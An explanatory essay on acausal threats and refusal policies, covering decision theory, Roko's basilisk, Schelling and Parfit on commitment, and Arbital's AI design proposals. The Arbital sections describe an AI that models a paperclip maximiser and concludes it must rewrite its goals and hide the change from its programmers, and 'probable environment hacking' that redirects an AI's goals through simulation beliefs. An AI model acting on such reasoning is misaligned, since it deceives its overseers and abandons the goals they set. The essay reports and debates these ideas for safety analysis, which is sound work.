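# Refusing to model or respond to extortioners as a defence against acausal threats

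## What an acausal threat is and why refusing might stop it

An acausal threat works through two agents' reasoning about each other, with no message or physical contact between them. The threatener predicts how the target would respond to the threat, and the target works out what the threatener would do and changes its behaviour accordingly. The idea belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and to game theory, which studies agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Much of the early work on it appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where the practical question was whether a target can make such threats pointless by refusing to go along with them.

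### Taking the message out of a threat

An ordinary threat consists of a demand, a penalty and a message linking the two. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion works, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If he refuses, Alice has to decide whether to press the button, and by then pressing it gains her nothing. As is typical of extortion, Alice threatens to leave Bob worse off than he would otherwise have been, and she would lose something herself by carrying out the threat.

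Bob learns from Alice's message what she wants and what she will do if she does not get it. The message is only weak evidence that she means it, since a bluffer would send the same words. But if Bob has a complete and accurate description of how Alice makes decisions, he can work out that she would press the button if he kept the money and leave it alone if he paid. The message then adds nothing to what he knows, so Alice does not need to send it. If Alice also has an equally good description of Bob, she can work out whether he would pay without waiting for his answer.

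Now suppose no signal can pass between Alice and Bob. Bob can no longer send money, so Alice must demand something he can do where he is, and the penalty must fall on something she can affect and he cares about. The threat still has all its parts, but they are now connected only by Alice's and Bob's predictions of each other.

Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* describes a friendly version of this kind of bargaining. Two players in separate rooms face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain. One player thinks of a deal, the other sees that thought in the simulation and mentally agrees, and the first sees the agreement in turn. Both cooperate, although no information has left either room. This is an example of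 acausal trade, which LessWrong's *Acausal trade* defines as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it. An acausal threat relies on the same kind of prediction but replaces the favour with a penalty. The target gains nothing from the arrangement and would have been better off if the threatener had never considered it.

### What each side has to know

Neither party to an acausal deal can rely on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, so the deal depends entirely on what each knows about the other. The target must think it reasonably likely that the threatener exists or will exist, and must know what the threatener wants. It must also be confident that the penalty depends on its own conduct, because otherwise it has no reason to comply. The threatener must know that the target has reached these conclusions, since a threat can't influence someone who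 has never thought of it. It must also predict how the target responds to them.

An example in the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* shows how much an acausal threat requires. Two agents live at different times, and each knows the other's source code. The later agent is programmed to do things the earlier agent likes if the earlier agent left it a large sum of money, and things the earlier agent dislikes otherwise. The earlier agent can read this in the code, so if it is certain that the later agent will exist, it seems to have a reason to leave the money, even though nobody yet exists to make a demand.

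Once the later agent is running, the earlier one has either left the money or not, and punishing it uses resources without changing that. An agent that considers only the effects of its acts would not punish, and the earlier agent could see this in the code and keep its money. An acausal threat therefore needs an unusual threatener that carries out penalties after they have stopped being useful to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, points out in remarks reprinted on the Alignment Forum that even such an agent would do better if the target believed in the penalty and the agent then did not carry it out. The target has to know enough to rule out this bluff.

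Perfect knowledge on both sides does not settle the outcome. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents who can read each other's code and simulate each other perfectly, and reaches no clear solution. Perhaps the target refuses and the threatener, foreseeing this, has no reason to make a threat. But at first sight it is just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to carrying out its threat and the target, foreseeing this, gives in. Most of the disagreement about refusal is over which of these two outcomes to expect, and why.

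### The price of a failed threat

A simple example illustrates the case for refusing. A crime boss has damaging secrets about a newly elected mayor and can demand something in return for silence. The figures below are utilities, which measure how good or bad an outcome is for each person. They assume that the boss carries out the threat whenever the mayor refuses.

| | Mayor gives in | Mayor refuses |
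|---|---|---|
| **Boss threatens** | Mayor −10, boss +20 | Mayor −100, boss −1 |
| **Boss does not threaten** | Mayor 0, boss 0 | Mayor 0, boss 0 |

Once the threat exists, giving in looks sensible, because a loss of 10 is better than a loss of 100. The mayor need not be sure that the boss is serious. If *q* is the probability that the boss would publish the secrets, refusing leads to an average loss of 100*q*, which is more than 10 whenever *q* is above 10%.

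The reason to refuse appears only from the boss's side of the table. Let *p* be the probability that the mayor gives in. The boss gains 20 with probability *p* and loses 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so the threat pays only when

20*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0.

The left side equals 21*p* − 1, so *p* must exceed 1/21, or about 4.8%. Below that, the boss does better by leaving the mayor alone, and the mayor ends up with 0, which is better than either outcome if the boss threatens. The mayor loses nothing by refusing if the boss foresees the refusal, but loses 100 if the boss doesn't.

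The same calculation works for any threat. Write *G* for what the threatener gains from success and *L* for what it loses by carrying out a threat that failed. The threat pays when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, which rearranges to

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

For Alice and her button, *G* is $1,000 and *L* is $500, so she needs the probability that Bob gives in to be above one third. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also gives Bob a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, a failed threat costs Alice $2,500, and her threshold rises to 2,500/3,500, about 71%. The formula does not include the target's potential loss, so the severity of the penalty matters to the threatener only if it makes the target more likely to give in.

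In the mayor's case, the boss breaks even if one threat in twenty-one succeeds. Even a mayor who refused nineteen times out of twenty would still be worth threatening, because giving in 5% of the time is just above that threshold. When a threatener gains much more from success than they lose from failure, refusal has to be nearly certain to deter them.

The refusal also has to be visible to the threatener, because the *p* in the formula is the threatener's estimate, whatever the target privately intends. A threatener that cannot tell targets apart can only use the share of the whole population that gives in, so a mayor who would refuse may still be threatened if most other mayors would give in.

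The derivation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the threatener loses something if the threat fails. If it can bluff without losing anything, *L* is zero and any chance of success makes the threat worth trying, although a target that predicts well would recognise the bluff. The second is that the threatener weighs the possible gain and loss before deciding. An unresponsive threatener makes its threat whatever the target's policy is, so the mayor who refuses loses 100.

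### Newcomb's problem and three theories of choice

Refusing looks wrong once the mayor has received the threat, but it looks right when one considers what the boss predicted beforehand. Decision theorists have argued over a simpler version of this conflict since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle he named after the physicist William Newcomb. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make the predictor 99% accurate.

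The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so tend to leave rich. If the 99% figure applies to either choice, those who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000.

Refusing a threat is a little like leaving the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem. Both are the worse act given what has already happened, but agents whom others expect to act that way tend to end up in better situations. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, though, a threatener has its own payoffs and may choose its policy based on the target's, so taking one box does not show that refusing threats is right.

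**Causal decision theory (CDT)** is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice cannot change their contents, and for the same reason it gives in to a threat that is credible enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, defenders of CDT can still accept that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box.

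**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** evaluates policies, which are rules for what an agent does in every situation it might face. The agent picks the policy that looked best before it made any observations, and keeps following it afterwards. A commitment is a step that removes or penalises an agent's later options. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a UDT agent is supposed to behave as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make.

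**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is the view that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in a predictor's model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an accurate predictor in effect has a copy of the agent in its mind. Because the copy will decide as the agent does, an FDT agent takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. They hold that FDT agents also resist extortion without needing binding commitments.

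None of this is settled. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, rejects the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks it is rational to take both boxes even when they are transparent, although people who take both mostly leave with $1,000 and people who take one mostly leave with a million. If he is right, the fact that refusers fare better does not by itself make refusing rational at the moment of choice, though it may still be a very good reason to become a refuser beforehand.

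### Where the idea came from

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, and decision theory soon became one of its main subjects. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* records that Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging that March. In this puzzle, a predictor asks you for money if a coin lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor gives you a far larger sum, but only if it expects that you would have paid when asked. On 13 August Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which described what became UDT, and in February 2010 Dai revised the theory so that agents choose whole policies. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) presented a forerunner of FDT in which agents take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

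These theories showed how agents could cooperate without contact, and in July 2010 a forum user named Roko asked whether they also allowed extortion without contact. Roko suggested that a future, otherwise benevolent AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about risks to human survival and did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. The thought experiment became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile whose glance kills. Roko meant it as an argument against building such an AI, as Rob Bensinger stresses in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*. Other users of the forum mostly rejected the argument.

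Yudkowsky's angry reply is more useful here than the post itself because it gives two pieces of advice. The first is not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to blackmail, and the second is to engage in beneficial acausal trades but ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail. Yudkowsky called this an obvious equilibrium but conceded that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of the theory.

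### Three policies of refusal

A refusal policy is any policy under which the target never does what a threat demands. The literature contains three main versions, which differ in how the target comes to refuse.

- **Not modelling extortioners.** The target never works out what a possible threatener would do to it, so the threatener has no prediction in the target's mind through which to exert pressure.
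- **Committing in advance.** The target does think about threats, and binds itself before any arrives, by a public pledge or, in the mayor's case, by unbreakable hypnosis, so that the threatener's estimate of *p* falls below *L*/(*G* + *L*).
- **Refusing without a prior commitment.** The target has bound itself to nothing, and refuses when the threat comes because refusing is part of the policy that was best from an updateless standpoint; Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits updateless agents with this ability, but only against "simple forms of blackmail".

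## The case for not modelling extortioners

An acausal threat can influence its target only through the target's own reasoning. If Bob never works through Alice's code, he will act as if she did not exist. Alice can foresee this, and she cannot tell him about the threat because no signal can pass between them. She would therefore gain nothing by making it.

Not modelling extortioners requires less of the target than the other refusal policies do. Bob needs no resolve, because he never reaches the point where complying looks better than refusing. He also needs no particular decision theory, since even a CDT agent cannot give in to a threat it has never thought of. Updateless agents are supposed to refuse even threats they know about, so they should not need ignorance, but this is little help to other targets.

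### Threats that never get through

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) makes the same point about ordinary threats. Extortion requires some way of telling the target what the alternatives are. A parent's threat has no effect on a child who is crying too loudly to hear it, and Schelling suspects that children sometimes know this.

The case of a witness in custody is closer to an acausal threat. If nobody can tell the witness what to say, nobody can intimidate the witness into false testimony. The witness may guess that someone will punish the wrong answer, but cannot comply without knowing which answer is wanted. A target with only a vague idea that hostile agents might exist is in much the same position. It has to work out what one of them would want before it can concede anything.

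A threat may fail even if its target hears it, because the target may not understand it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recalls how British and American diplomats warned Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister, in the early 1950s of what would happen to his country if he stayed obstinate over its oil. They apparently could not tell whether he understood them. Schelling compares this to threatening a puppy with death if it wets the floor.

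Being out of reach protects a target only if the threatener knows that the target can't be reached. A threatener who wrongly believes a threat will get through may make it, fail to sway the target, and then have to carry it out, which leaves both sides worse off. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to show that no messages are getting through by avoiding eye contact, ignoring jeers, and acting as if they cannot tell one rioter from another.

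The secret ballot protects voters by cutting off communication from the target to the threatener. Secrecy has to be compulsory, because otherwise someone could bully voters into proving how they had voted. When voters cannot prove this, a threatener cannot tie punishment to the actual vote, so the threat fails. Ignorance probably also protects a target better when the target cannot give it up, since threateners have more reason for hope if the target could start modelling them whenever it liked.

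### When information makes a player worse off

Someone who decides alone cannot lose by receiving free information, because they can always ignore it. In a game, information can hurt the player who receives it, because the other players respond to what they think that player knows. *Thomas C. Schelling’s “Strategy of Conflict”*, a LessWrong post on the book, illustrates this with two people who parachute into unknown mountains and have to find each other. Both have radios and would normally agree on a convenient meeting point, but one of them deliberately breaks their own radio so that it can transmit but not receive. That person then sits on a hill while the other spends two days climbing to it.

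The mayor from the earlier example can do something similar. Suppose the crime boss can make the threat only by letter. If the mayor reads the letter and gives in, the mayor loses 10. If the mayor's staff burn all such letters unopened and the boss knows it, the boss does not write and the mayor loses nothing. If the mayor secretly reads the letters but the boss still believes the staff burn them, the boss still does not write and the mayor again loses nothing. The loss of 10 therefore comes from the boss knowing that the mayor reads them.

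### How much ignorance is enough

The calculation for the mayor can be extended to a target that sometimes thinks about the threatener and sometimes does not. Let *m* be the probability that the target models the threatener well enough to understand the threat, and *g* the probability that it gives in once it has done so. The threat succeeds only if both happen, so the probability of success is *mg*. With the boss's payoffs, a gain of 20 from success and a loss of 1 from failure, the threat pays only when

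20*mg* − (1 − *mg*) > 0, that is, when *mg* > 1/21.

| Probability of giving in after modelling (*g*) | The threat does not pay if *m* is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 23.8% |
| 10% | 47.6% |
| 4% | any value of *m* will do |

A target that always gives in must therefore keep *m* below 4.8%. A target that gives in less often can safely model the extortioner more often, and one that gives in only 4% of the time is safe even if it always does. In general, a threat is worth making when *mg* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). Alice's threshold was one third, so a Bob who always gave in would be safe as long as his chance of modelling her was below one in three.

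An acausal threat does not expire, so the target becomes more likely to understand it as time passes. Suppose the target has a 1% chance each year of coming to understand the threat. Then *m* is 3.9% after four years and 4.9% after five, which is already too high for a target that always gives in.

All this assumes that the boss punishes every failure to comply, whether or not the mayor understood the demand. Some threateners might punish only those who understood and refused. Roko's hypothetical AI, for example, punished people who had known about the risks and not given enough. Such a threatener's expected gain is *m*(20*g* − (1 − *g*)), which is positive whenever *g* exceeds 1/21, however small *m* is, so ignorance no longer deters the threat. It still protects the target, because a target that has not understood the threat is not punished, and one that always gives in loses only 10*m*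 on average.

Schelling describes a motorist who gets this sort of exemption by taking care not to look at a policeman. If the motorist saw the policeman's signal and ignored it, the policeman would have to ticket him for insubordination, but he has little reason to bother with a driver who may only seem stupid.

### Keeping an AI from thinking about aliens

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* bases a proposal for AI design on Yudkowsky's advice not to think about distant blackmailers in detail. The entry discusses what might go wrong if an AI built on Earth began to model alien civilisations that might contain a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human.

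An AI that models extortioners might simulate a hostile superintelligence in such detail that the simulated mind escapes. It might also come to believe that it is living in a simulation, which could let the simulator control its beliefs about the world. Finally, it might create and possibly harm conscious beings inside its own models, which Arbital calls mindcrime.

The remaining danger is an acausal threat. In Arbital's example, the AI models a paperclip maximiser, an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI concludes that the maximiser will do something very bad unless the AI rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. The AI works out the demand, the penalty and the instruction to keep quiet by itself, without receiving anything from outside.

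Arbital proposes that the first advanced AI should not think about aliens at all, unless it is a Sovereign, Arbital's term for an AI that acts autonomously in the world at full scale. For anything less, Arbital identifies no task that requires thinking about distant superintelligences. The restriction would still be hard to build. A capable AI would normally try to understand its surroundings, and it would encounter the subject if it investigated, for example, why humans have seen no sign of alien life. The designers would have to remove its reason for investigating and also stop it from forming beliefs about the answer.

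### Probable environment hacking

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, which Yudkowsky edited with others, is about the belief that one lives in a simulation. It describes an attack called probable environment hacking, which works on an AI whose goals refer to the causes of what it senses. One such design is DWIM, short for "do what I mean". The AI receives keystrokes, infers that programmers typed them, and tries to do what those programmers really wanted. Changing its belief about who is behind the keystrokes therefore changes what it tries to do.

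The attack then goes as follows.

1. The AI asks what is causing its inputs. It considers that superintelligences may exist far away, and it models how one of them would behave.
2. The superintelligence in this model would like to control the part of the universe that the AI can affect. For a comparatively small cost, it could simulate a great many AIs that cannot tell themselves apart from this one.
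3. The modelled superintelligence uses a logical decision theory, a family that includes UDT and FDT. It therefore treats its own choice as linked to the AI's prediction of that choice, and reasons that if it runs the simulations the AI will predict them.
4. The AI accordingly predicts that the simulations exist. If there are a million simulated AIs and one original, and it considers itself equally likely to be any of them, its chance of being the original is about one in a million.
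5. The AI concludes that the superintelligence is probably behind the keystrokes, and so it now serves whatever wishes the superintelligence has given to the "programmers".

According to Arbital, this should succeed by default under three conditions. The AI must reason about the causes of its sense data roughly as described. It must think that distant superintelligences are likely to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in the AI's region of the universe. Finally, a change in the AI's beliefs about its environment must be able to redirect its goals.

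According to Arbital, the immediate harm comes from the local AI's own model of the superintelligence, which does nothing to the AI directly. The superintelligence would even prefer not to run the simulations, as long as the AI expects them. The attack has no physical channel that the designers could block, but it fails if the AI never models the superintelligence, because every later step depends on that one.

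The entry also suggests safeguards for an AI that does take the first step. Alarms could sound when the AI starts to imagine distant superintelligences working out how to hack it. Designers could also make dangerous actions depend on something the AI senses directly, such as a switch pressed by a person, so that a change in its beliefs would not be enough to trigger them.

This attack is not strictly a threat, because the AI obeys only because it is mistaken about whom it is working for. But a simulator could use the same beliefs to threaten an AI, and the idea began as a threat. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Rolf Nelson raised it on the SL4 message board in 2007. He wanted to deter a rogue AI from destroying humanity by making it suspect that it was in a simulation designed to deter unfriendly behaviour.

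*Things that could go wrong*, a December 2007 post on Nelson's blog, listed what might make an AI "deterrence-proof". The first item was that the AI might destroy the world before it considered whether it was in a simulation. Nelson was looking at the problem from the threatener's side, where a target that had not yet thought about the threat was an obstacle.

### The behaviorist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a broader restriction that would include the ban on modelling aliens. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks its users give it. A behaviorist genie could understand material objects and technology very well, but it could model minds only in ways its designers had approved. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied behaviour without discussing people's inner mental processes. The hope is that this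 one restriction might reduce several dangers, including mindcrime, manipulation of the programmers and the modelling of hostile superintelligences.

Arbital describes two ways of building such an AI. The first may modify itself, but it can detect when a problem is about to require modelling a mind, and then switches to an approved kind of model. The second does not improve itself and runs on algorithms its designers understand. They would shape its abilities so that it was never much good at modelling people or superintelligences. Human monitors could review each new subject before the AI thought about it, and never approve distant superintelligences. But they would have to be vigilant, especially if the AI requested a new subject every second.

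Excluding aliens may be the easiest part of the design. An AI on Earth that cannot model humans properly will have gaps throughout its picture of the world, because humans affect nearly everything around it. No aliens are visible, so leaving them out should do little damage to that picture. The wider restriction also keeps the AI from understanding people or itself. According to Arbital, such an AI can't help much with working out what people value, and its designers would still have to solve most of the other problems of making a genie safe.

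### Christiano's objections

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with much of this in comments beneath Arbital's entry on modelling distant superintelligences. He called the worry about simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning" and gave three reasons. First, the worry would matter only if AI development on Earth were so slow that having an AI speculate about aliens was a much better way to make progress, and development that slow would already have failed for other reasons. Second, an AI with enough computing power to run such a simulation would also be thinking about how to think, so the real question would be whether it judged its own robustness correctly, which designers have to ensure anyway. Third, AI researchers will dismiss such concerns as crazy, which makes it harder to raise better-founded concerns that also sound strange.

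Yudkowsky replied with the more specific case of an AI that its designers make safe by limiting what it wants, so that it uses only a fraction of its very large intelligence. If this AI models a hostile mind in depth, it contains a mind that is smaller than itself but has no such limits. He argued that designers who direct an AI to model hostile minds without considering this problem should expect disaster. He agreed that the problem would not be high on a list of things to explain to people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously.

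The reply answers Christiano's first two reasons only for AIs of this limited kind, and it concerns the risk of a simulated mind breaking out. A threat can work without a breakout, because the AI only has to predict what the paperclip maximiser would do, and it might do this with a rough model that could never escape.

Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, distinguishes a mild form of probable environment hacking from a severe one. In the mild form, the AI makes a few mistakes because it believes it might be in a simulation. People correct these mistakes, and designers can limit the total damage, though they must still ensure that a few simultaneous mistakes are not catastrophic. In the severe form, the AI is about 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of mistakes before changing its mind. Christiano regards this as a failure of learning, because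 a competent AI should have learned to stop predicting that it is in a simulation after a hundred such predictions had turned out wrong.

Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the belief would be mistaken. Simulating an early AI takes very little compute, so if the AI could detect a bluff, a distant superintelligence would actually run the simulations. The AI would then be right about how many copies existed, and a safeguard that removed only false beliefs would leave this one in place. Christiano holds that the error lies in treating oneself as equally likely to be any of the copies, and that calling the resulting belief true or false presupposes too much philosophy. The two disagree mainly about step 4. If Christiano is right, designers can let the AI think about aliens as long as it learns sensibly from experience, whereas Yudkowsky's view gives them a reason to stop it at step 1.

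Christiano doubted that anyone would accept the behaviorist genie's large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety, unless all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed and the world, or a group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated. Christiano also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier, because an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in some other way.

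A further, unsigned comment is more damaging to the whole approach. Its writer argues that if humans can imagine these scenarios, trying to prevent sophisticated AI systems from considering them is "pretty futile". An AI trained on public text could read about them on Arbital without having to imagine them.

### Knowing what to avoid

A person has to recognise a thought in order to avoid it. A filter that shuts down every attempt to model a distant civilisation needs some way to identify such attempts, and a person who decides not to think about threateners has already begun thinking about them. The decision also cannot undo what the person has learned. Schelling notes that no player "can persuasively commit himself to forget something".

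The example of the witness in custody suggests a partial answer. A target can know that threateners may exist without knowing what any of them wants, and if it models them no further, it has no demand to comply with. This works better when the demand is obscure, because the target would have to model the threatener closely to discover it. If the target can guess the demand as soon as it thinks of the threatener, as with the paperclip maximiser, it has very little chance to stop before it knows what the threatener wants.

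Arbital's proposal partly avoids the difficulty because the programmers know which subjects are dangerous, so the AI does not have to. A person who tries to follow the same policy alone has to know which subjects are dangerous in order to avoid thinking about them.

A target can also learn of a threat from other people. Everyone who read Roko's post learned of the threat, whether they wanted to or not, and anyone who would benefit from the demand has a motive to publicise the threat. Suppose a target that always gives in has a 2% chance of thinking of the threat by itself and an independent 3% chance of hearing about it from someone else. Then *m* is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%, which is above the crime boss's threshold even though neither risk alone would be.

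### Proving ignorance

Like *p*, *m* is the threatener's own estimate, and ignorance is hard to prove because it looks just like pretended ignorance from outside. The LessWrong post on Schelling's book includes a personal example of pretended ignorance. Its writer had found that ignoring an ex-partner's repeated threats only led to escalation. The writer succeeded by blocking the phone number and email address, staying away from home, and pretending not to have received any message that got through.

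An acausal threatener that predicts its target accurately should be able to tell real ignorance from pretended ignorance. A less accurate threatener may threaten an ignorant target by mistake if most similar targets do think about threateners. The target then loses 100 and never finds out why, when it would have lost 10 by giving in.

The threatener can also use ignorance. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked what would happen if both parachutists had read Schelling. Another answered that the game would be equivalent to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each parachutist would break their radio with some probability, so sometimes both would do so. Similarly, a threatener could decline to find out whether its target was listening, and carry out its threats either way.

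### What ignorance costs

Not modelling other agents also rules out acausal trade. A target that avoids thinking about distant agents will find it hard to follow Yudkowsky's advice to accept good trades and ignore blackmail, because it usually has to model an agent to find out which of the two is on offer. Losing these trades may matter little to an AI that only performs limited tasks for its users, but it could matter a lot to an agent with much to offer and many possible partners.

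Ignorance does not stop an unresponsive threatener. Suppose that a fraction *u* of crime bosses are unresponsive and punish any mayor who does not comply, while the rest threaten only when they expect to gain from it. If all the bosses know that a mayor is ignorant of threats, the mayor loses 100 to each unresponsive boss and nothing to the others, an average of 100*u* per boss. A mayor who understands every threat and always gives in loses 10 to every boss. Ignorance is the better policy when *u* is below 10%. Above that, the mayor would do better to read the threats and give in.

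## The case for committing in advance never to give in

A target that understands a threat, and so can no longer rely on ignorance, can still make itself unable to give in. Suppose a hypnotist leaves the mayor incapable of conceding anything under threat, and the crime boss knows this. The boss can't gain 20 and would lose 1 by carrying out a threat, so the boss can only lose by threatening the mayor. The mayor can therefore end up with 0 even after reading every letter the boss might send.

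The argument for committing in advance never to give in is older than the idea of an acausal threat. Schelling worked it out for bargaining in the 1950s, and philosophers later argued over whether an agent that binds itself this way acts rationally. Several governments have tried making this commitment with kidnappers.

### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that freedom of choice is often a weakness in a negotiation, because the other side can exploit an agent's freedom to back down. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

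His main example is a house sale. The seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can say $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than walking away. Once the seller has seen the bet, the only options are $16,000 and no sale.

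Bob could protect himself from Alice in the same way. If he is sure she will press her button, paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000. Refusing would become cheaper if he signed a contract to forfeit more than $9,000 to a third person whenever he paid her. He would have to pledge something besides his savings, such as future wages, because paying Alice would leave him with only $9,000.

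The third person is the weak point of both arrangements. The seller can offer that person a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third person collects nothing if the buyer keeps to the limit, so even a small sum is attractive. Alice could make the same kind of offer to whoever holds Bob's contract. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much.

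A target can also change what it cares about. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling reports hearing that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate values that make disciplinary threats less effective. Someone who is careless about being hurt, or who often loses self-control, is hard to deter with punishment.

### A drug that makes threats useless

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes an extreme case called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and orders the owner to open a safe full of gold. He says he will start shooting the owner's children one by one unless he gets the gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away.

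Giving in and refusing are both dangerous. If the robber gets the gold, he may kill the family anyway, because they could describe his car to the police. If the owner refuses, the robber may shoot a child to show that he is serious. But the owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. He reels about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and so wants them killed. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more.

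Threats can no longer make the owner open the safe, so the robber's best option is to flee. He also has less reason to kill the owner, who no longer seems likely to write down the number of the robber's car. The owner might hurt himself or his children while the drug lasts, but he has no gun, and this danger is much smaller than the one he has escaped.

Parfit concludes that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory of rationality, even though it makes the owner behave very irrationally. He calls this "rational irrationality".

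The owner commits himself after the robber has made the threat, and the commitment still works because the robber has not yet decided whether to shoot. It would not work on a robber who had bound himself to shoot whatever the owner did.

### Gauthier and Parfit on ignoring threats

The drug soon wears off, but Parfit also considers a lasting change of character. A "threat-ignorer" always ignores threats, and a "threat-fulfiller" always carries out their own, in either case even when they know that this will make things worse for them. Parfit assumes that everyone is transparent, meaning that nobody can deceive anyone else about what they are disposed to do. He argues that if threat-fulfillers exist in such a world, people should respond by becoming threat-ignorers.

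He illustrates this with two people on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and makes the other work as a slave by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb that could blow up the island. The slave then manages to become a threat-ignorer. Since any further threat would end in both their deaths, the threats stop and the slave is free.

Then, by bad luck, the threatener forgets for a moment that the target has become a threat-ignorer, and threatens to blow them both up unless the target hands over a coconut. The target refuses, and both die. Parfit holds that becoming a threat-ignorer was rational, because it offered a very large benefit at a small risk. But he holds that refusing to hand over the coconut was not rational, because the target knew that refusing would be disastrous and would help nobody.

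The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He wanted to show that keeping a promise can be rational even when breaking it would benefit the person who made it, so he argued that people should judge the rationality of dispositions first, and count an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the person who has it. The same reasoning seems to apply to a threat-ignorer who refuses the coconut.

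Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, traces Gauthier's several revisions of this view. Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one had good reason, when acquiring it, to expect it to make one's life go better. He accepted the implication that the target should refuse to hand over the coconut and die. He later added that one must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition was beneficial. The fatal threat usually removes that reason, so the target may hand over the coconut.

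In Parfit's next version of the example, the disposition once saved the target's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition was beneficial overall, so on Gauthier's revised view the target should still refuse and die minutes before being rescued. Gauthier could avoid this by saying that people should act on a disposition only while having it is beneficial. But people could then break a promise whenever they could do so secretly and profitably, and his defence of promise-keeping would fail.

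In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier defended carrying out intentions to cooperate, but no longer defended carrying out threats to retaliate that had failed to deter. A commitment to refuse extortion faces a similar problem if it fails to deter the extortioner, because the target would then do better by giving in.

Gauthier's remaining argument was that a policy and the acts it requires are either both rational or both irrational, so anyone who accepts the policy cannot call the acts irrational. Parfit replies that the benefit comes from having the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. He adds that a belief's usefulness does not make it true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rationality requires wearing a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but false.

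Both philosophers would advise a target to commit, but their dispute affects how it should do so. If refusing will be irrational when the time comes, a clear-thinking target may be unable to rely on simply deciding to refuse. It may need a drug, hypnosis, a contract or a false belief about rationality, all of which have drawbacks. If Gauthier was right, resolving to refuse might be enough.

### What makes a commitment credible

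A commitment has to be hard to reverse. Schelling describes a buyer acting for a board of directors that has set a limit of $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The buyer can't go above the limit, and the seller has no time to change the directors' minds.

An exception can undo a commitment never to give in to threats. Gauthier, whom Parfit quotes, pointed out that any exception for threats that would be disastrous to ignore may make the disposition less valuable. A threatener who knows about the exception has a reason to make threats that would be disastrous to ignore.

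The threatener must also be able to see or predict the commitment. Schelling calls a commitment a needless loss of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. The commitment is hard to prove, because someone who would give in to a large threat may still ignore small ones to gain a reputation for firmness. Parfit notes that others know this, so ignoring a small threat proves little about how a person would respond to a large one. He thinks a threat-fulfiller should welcome infallible lie detectors, and a sincere threat-ignorer has the same reason to welcome them.

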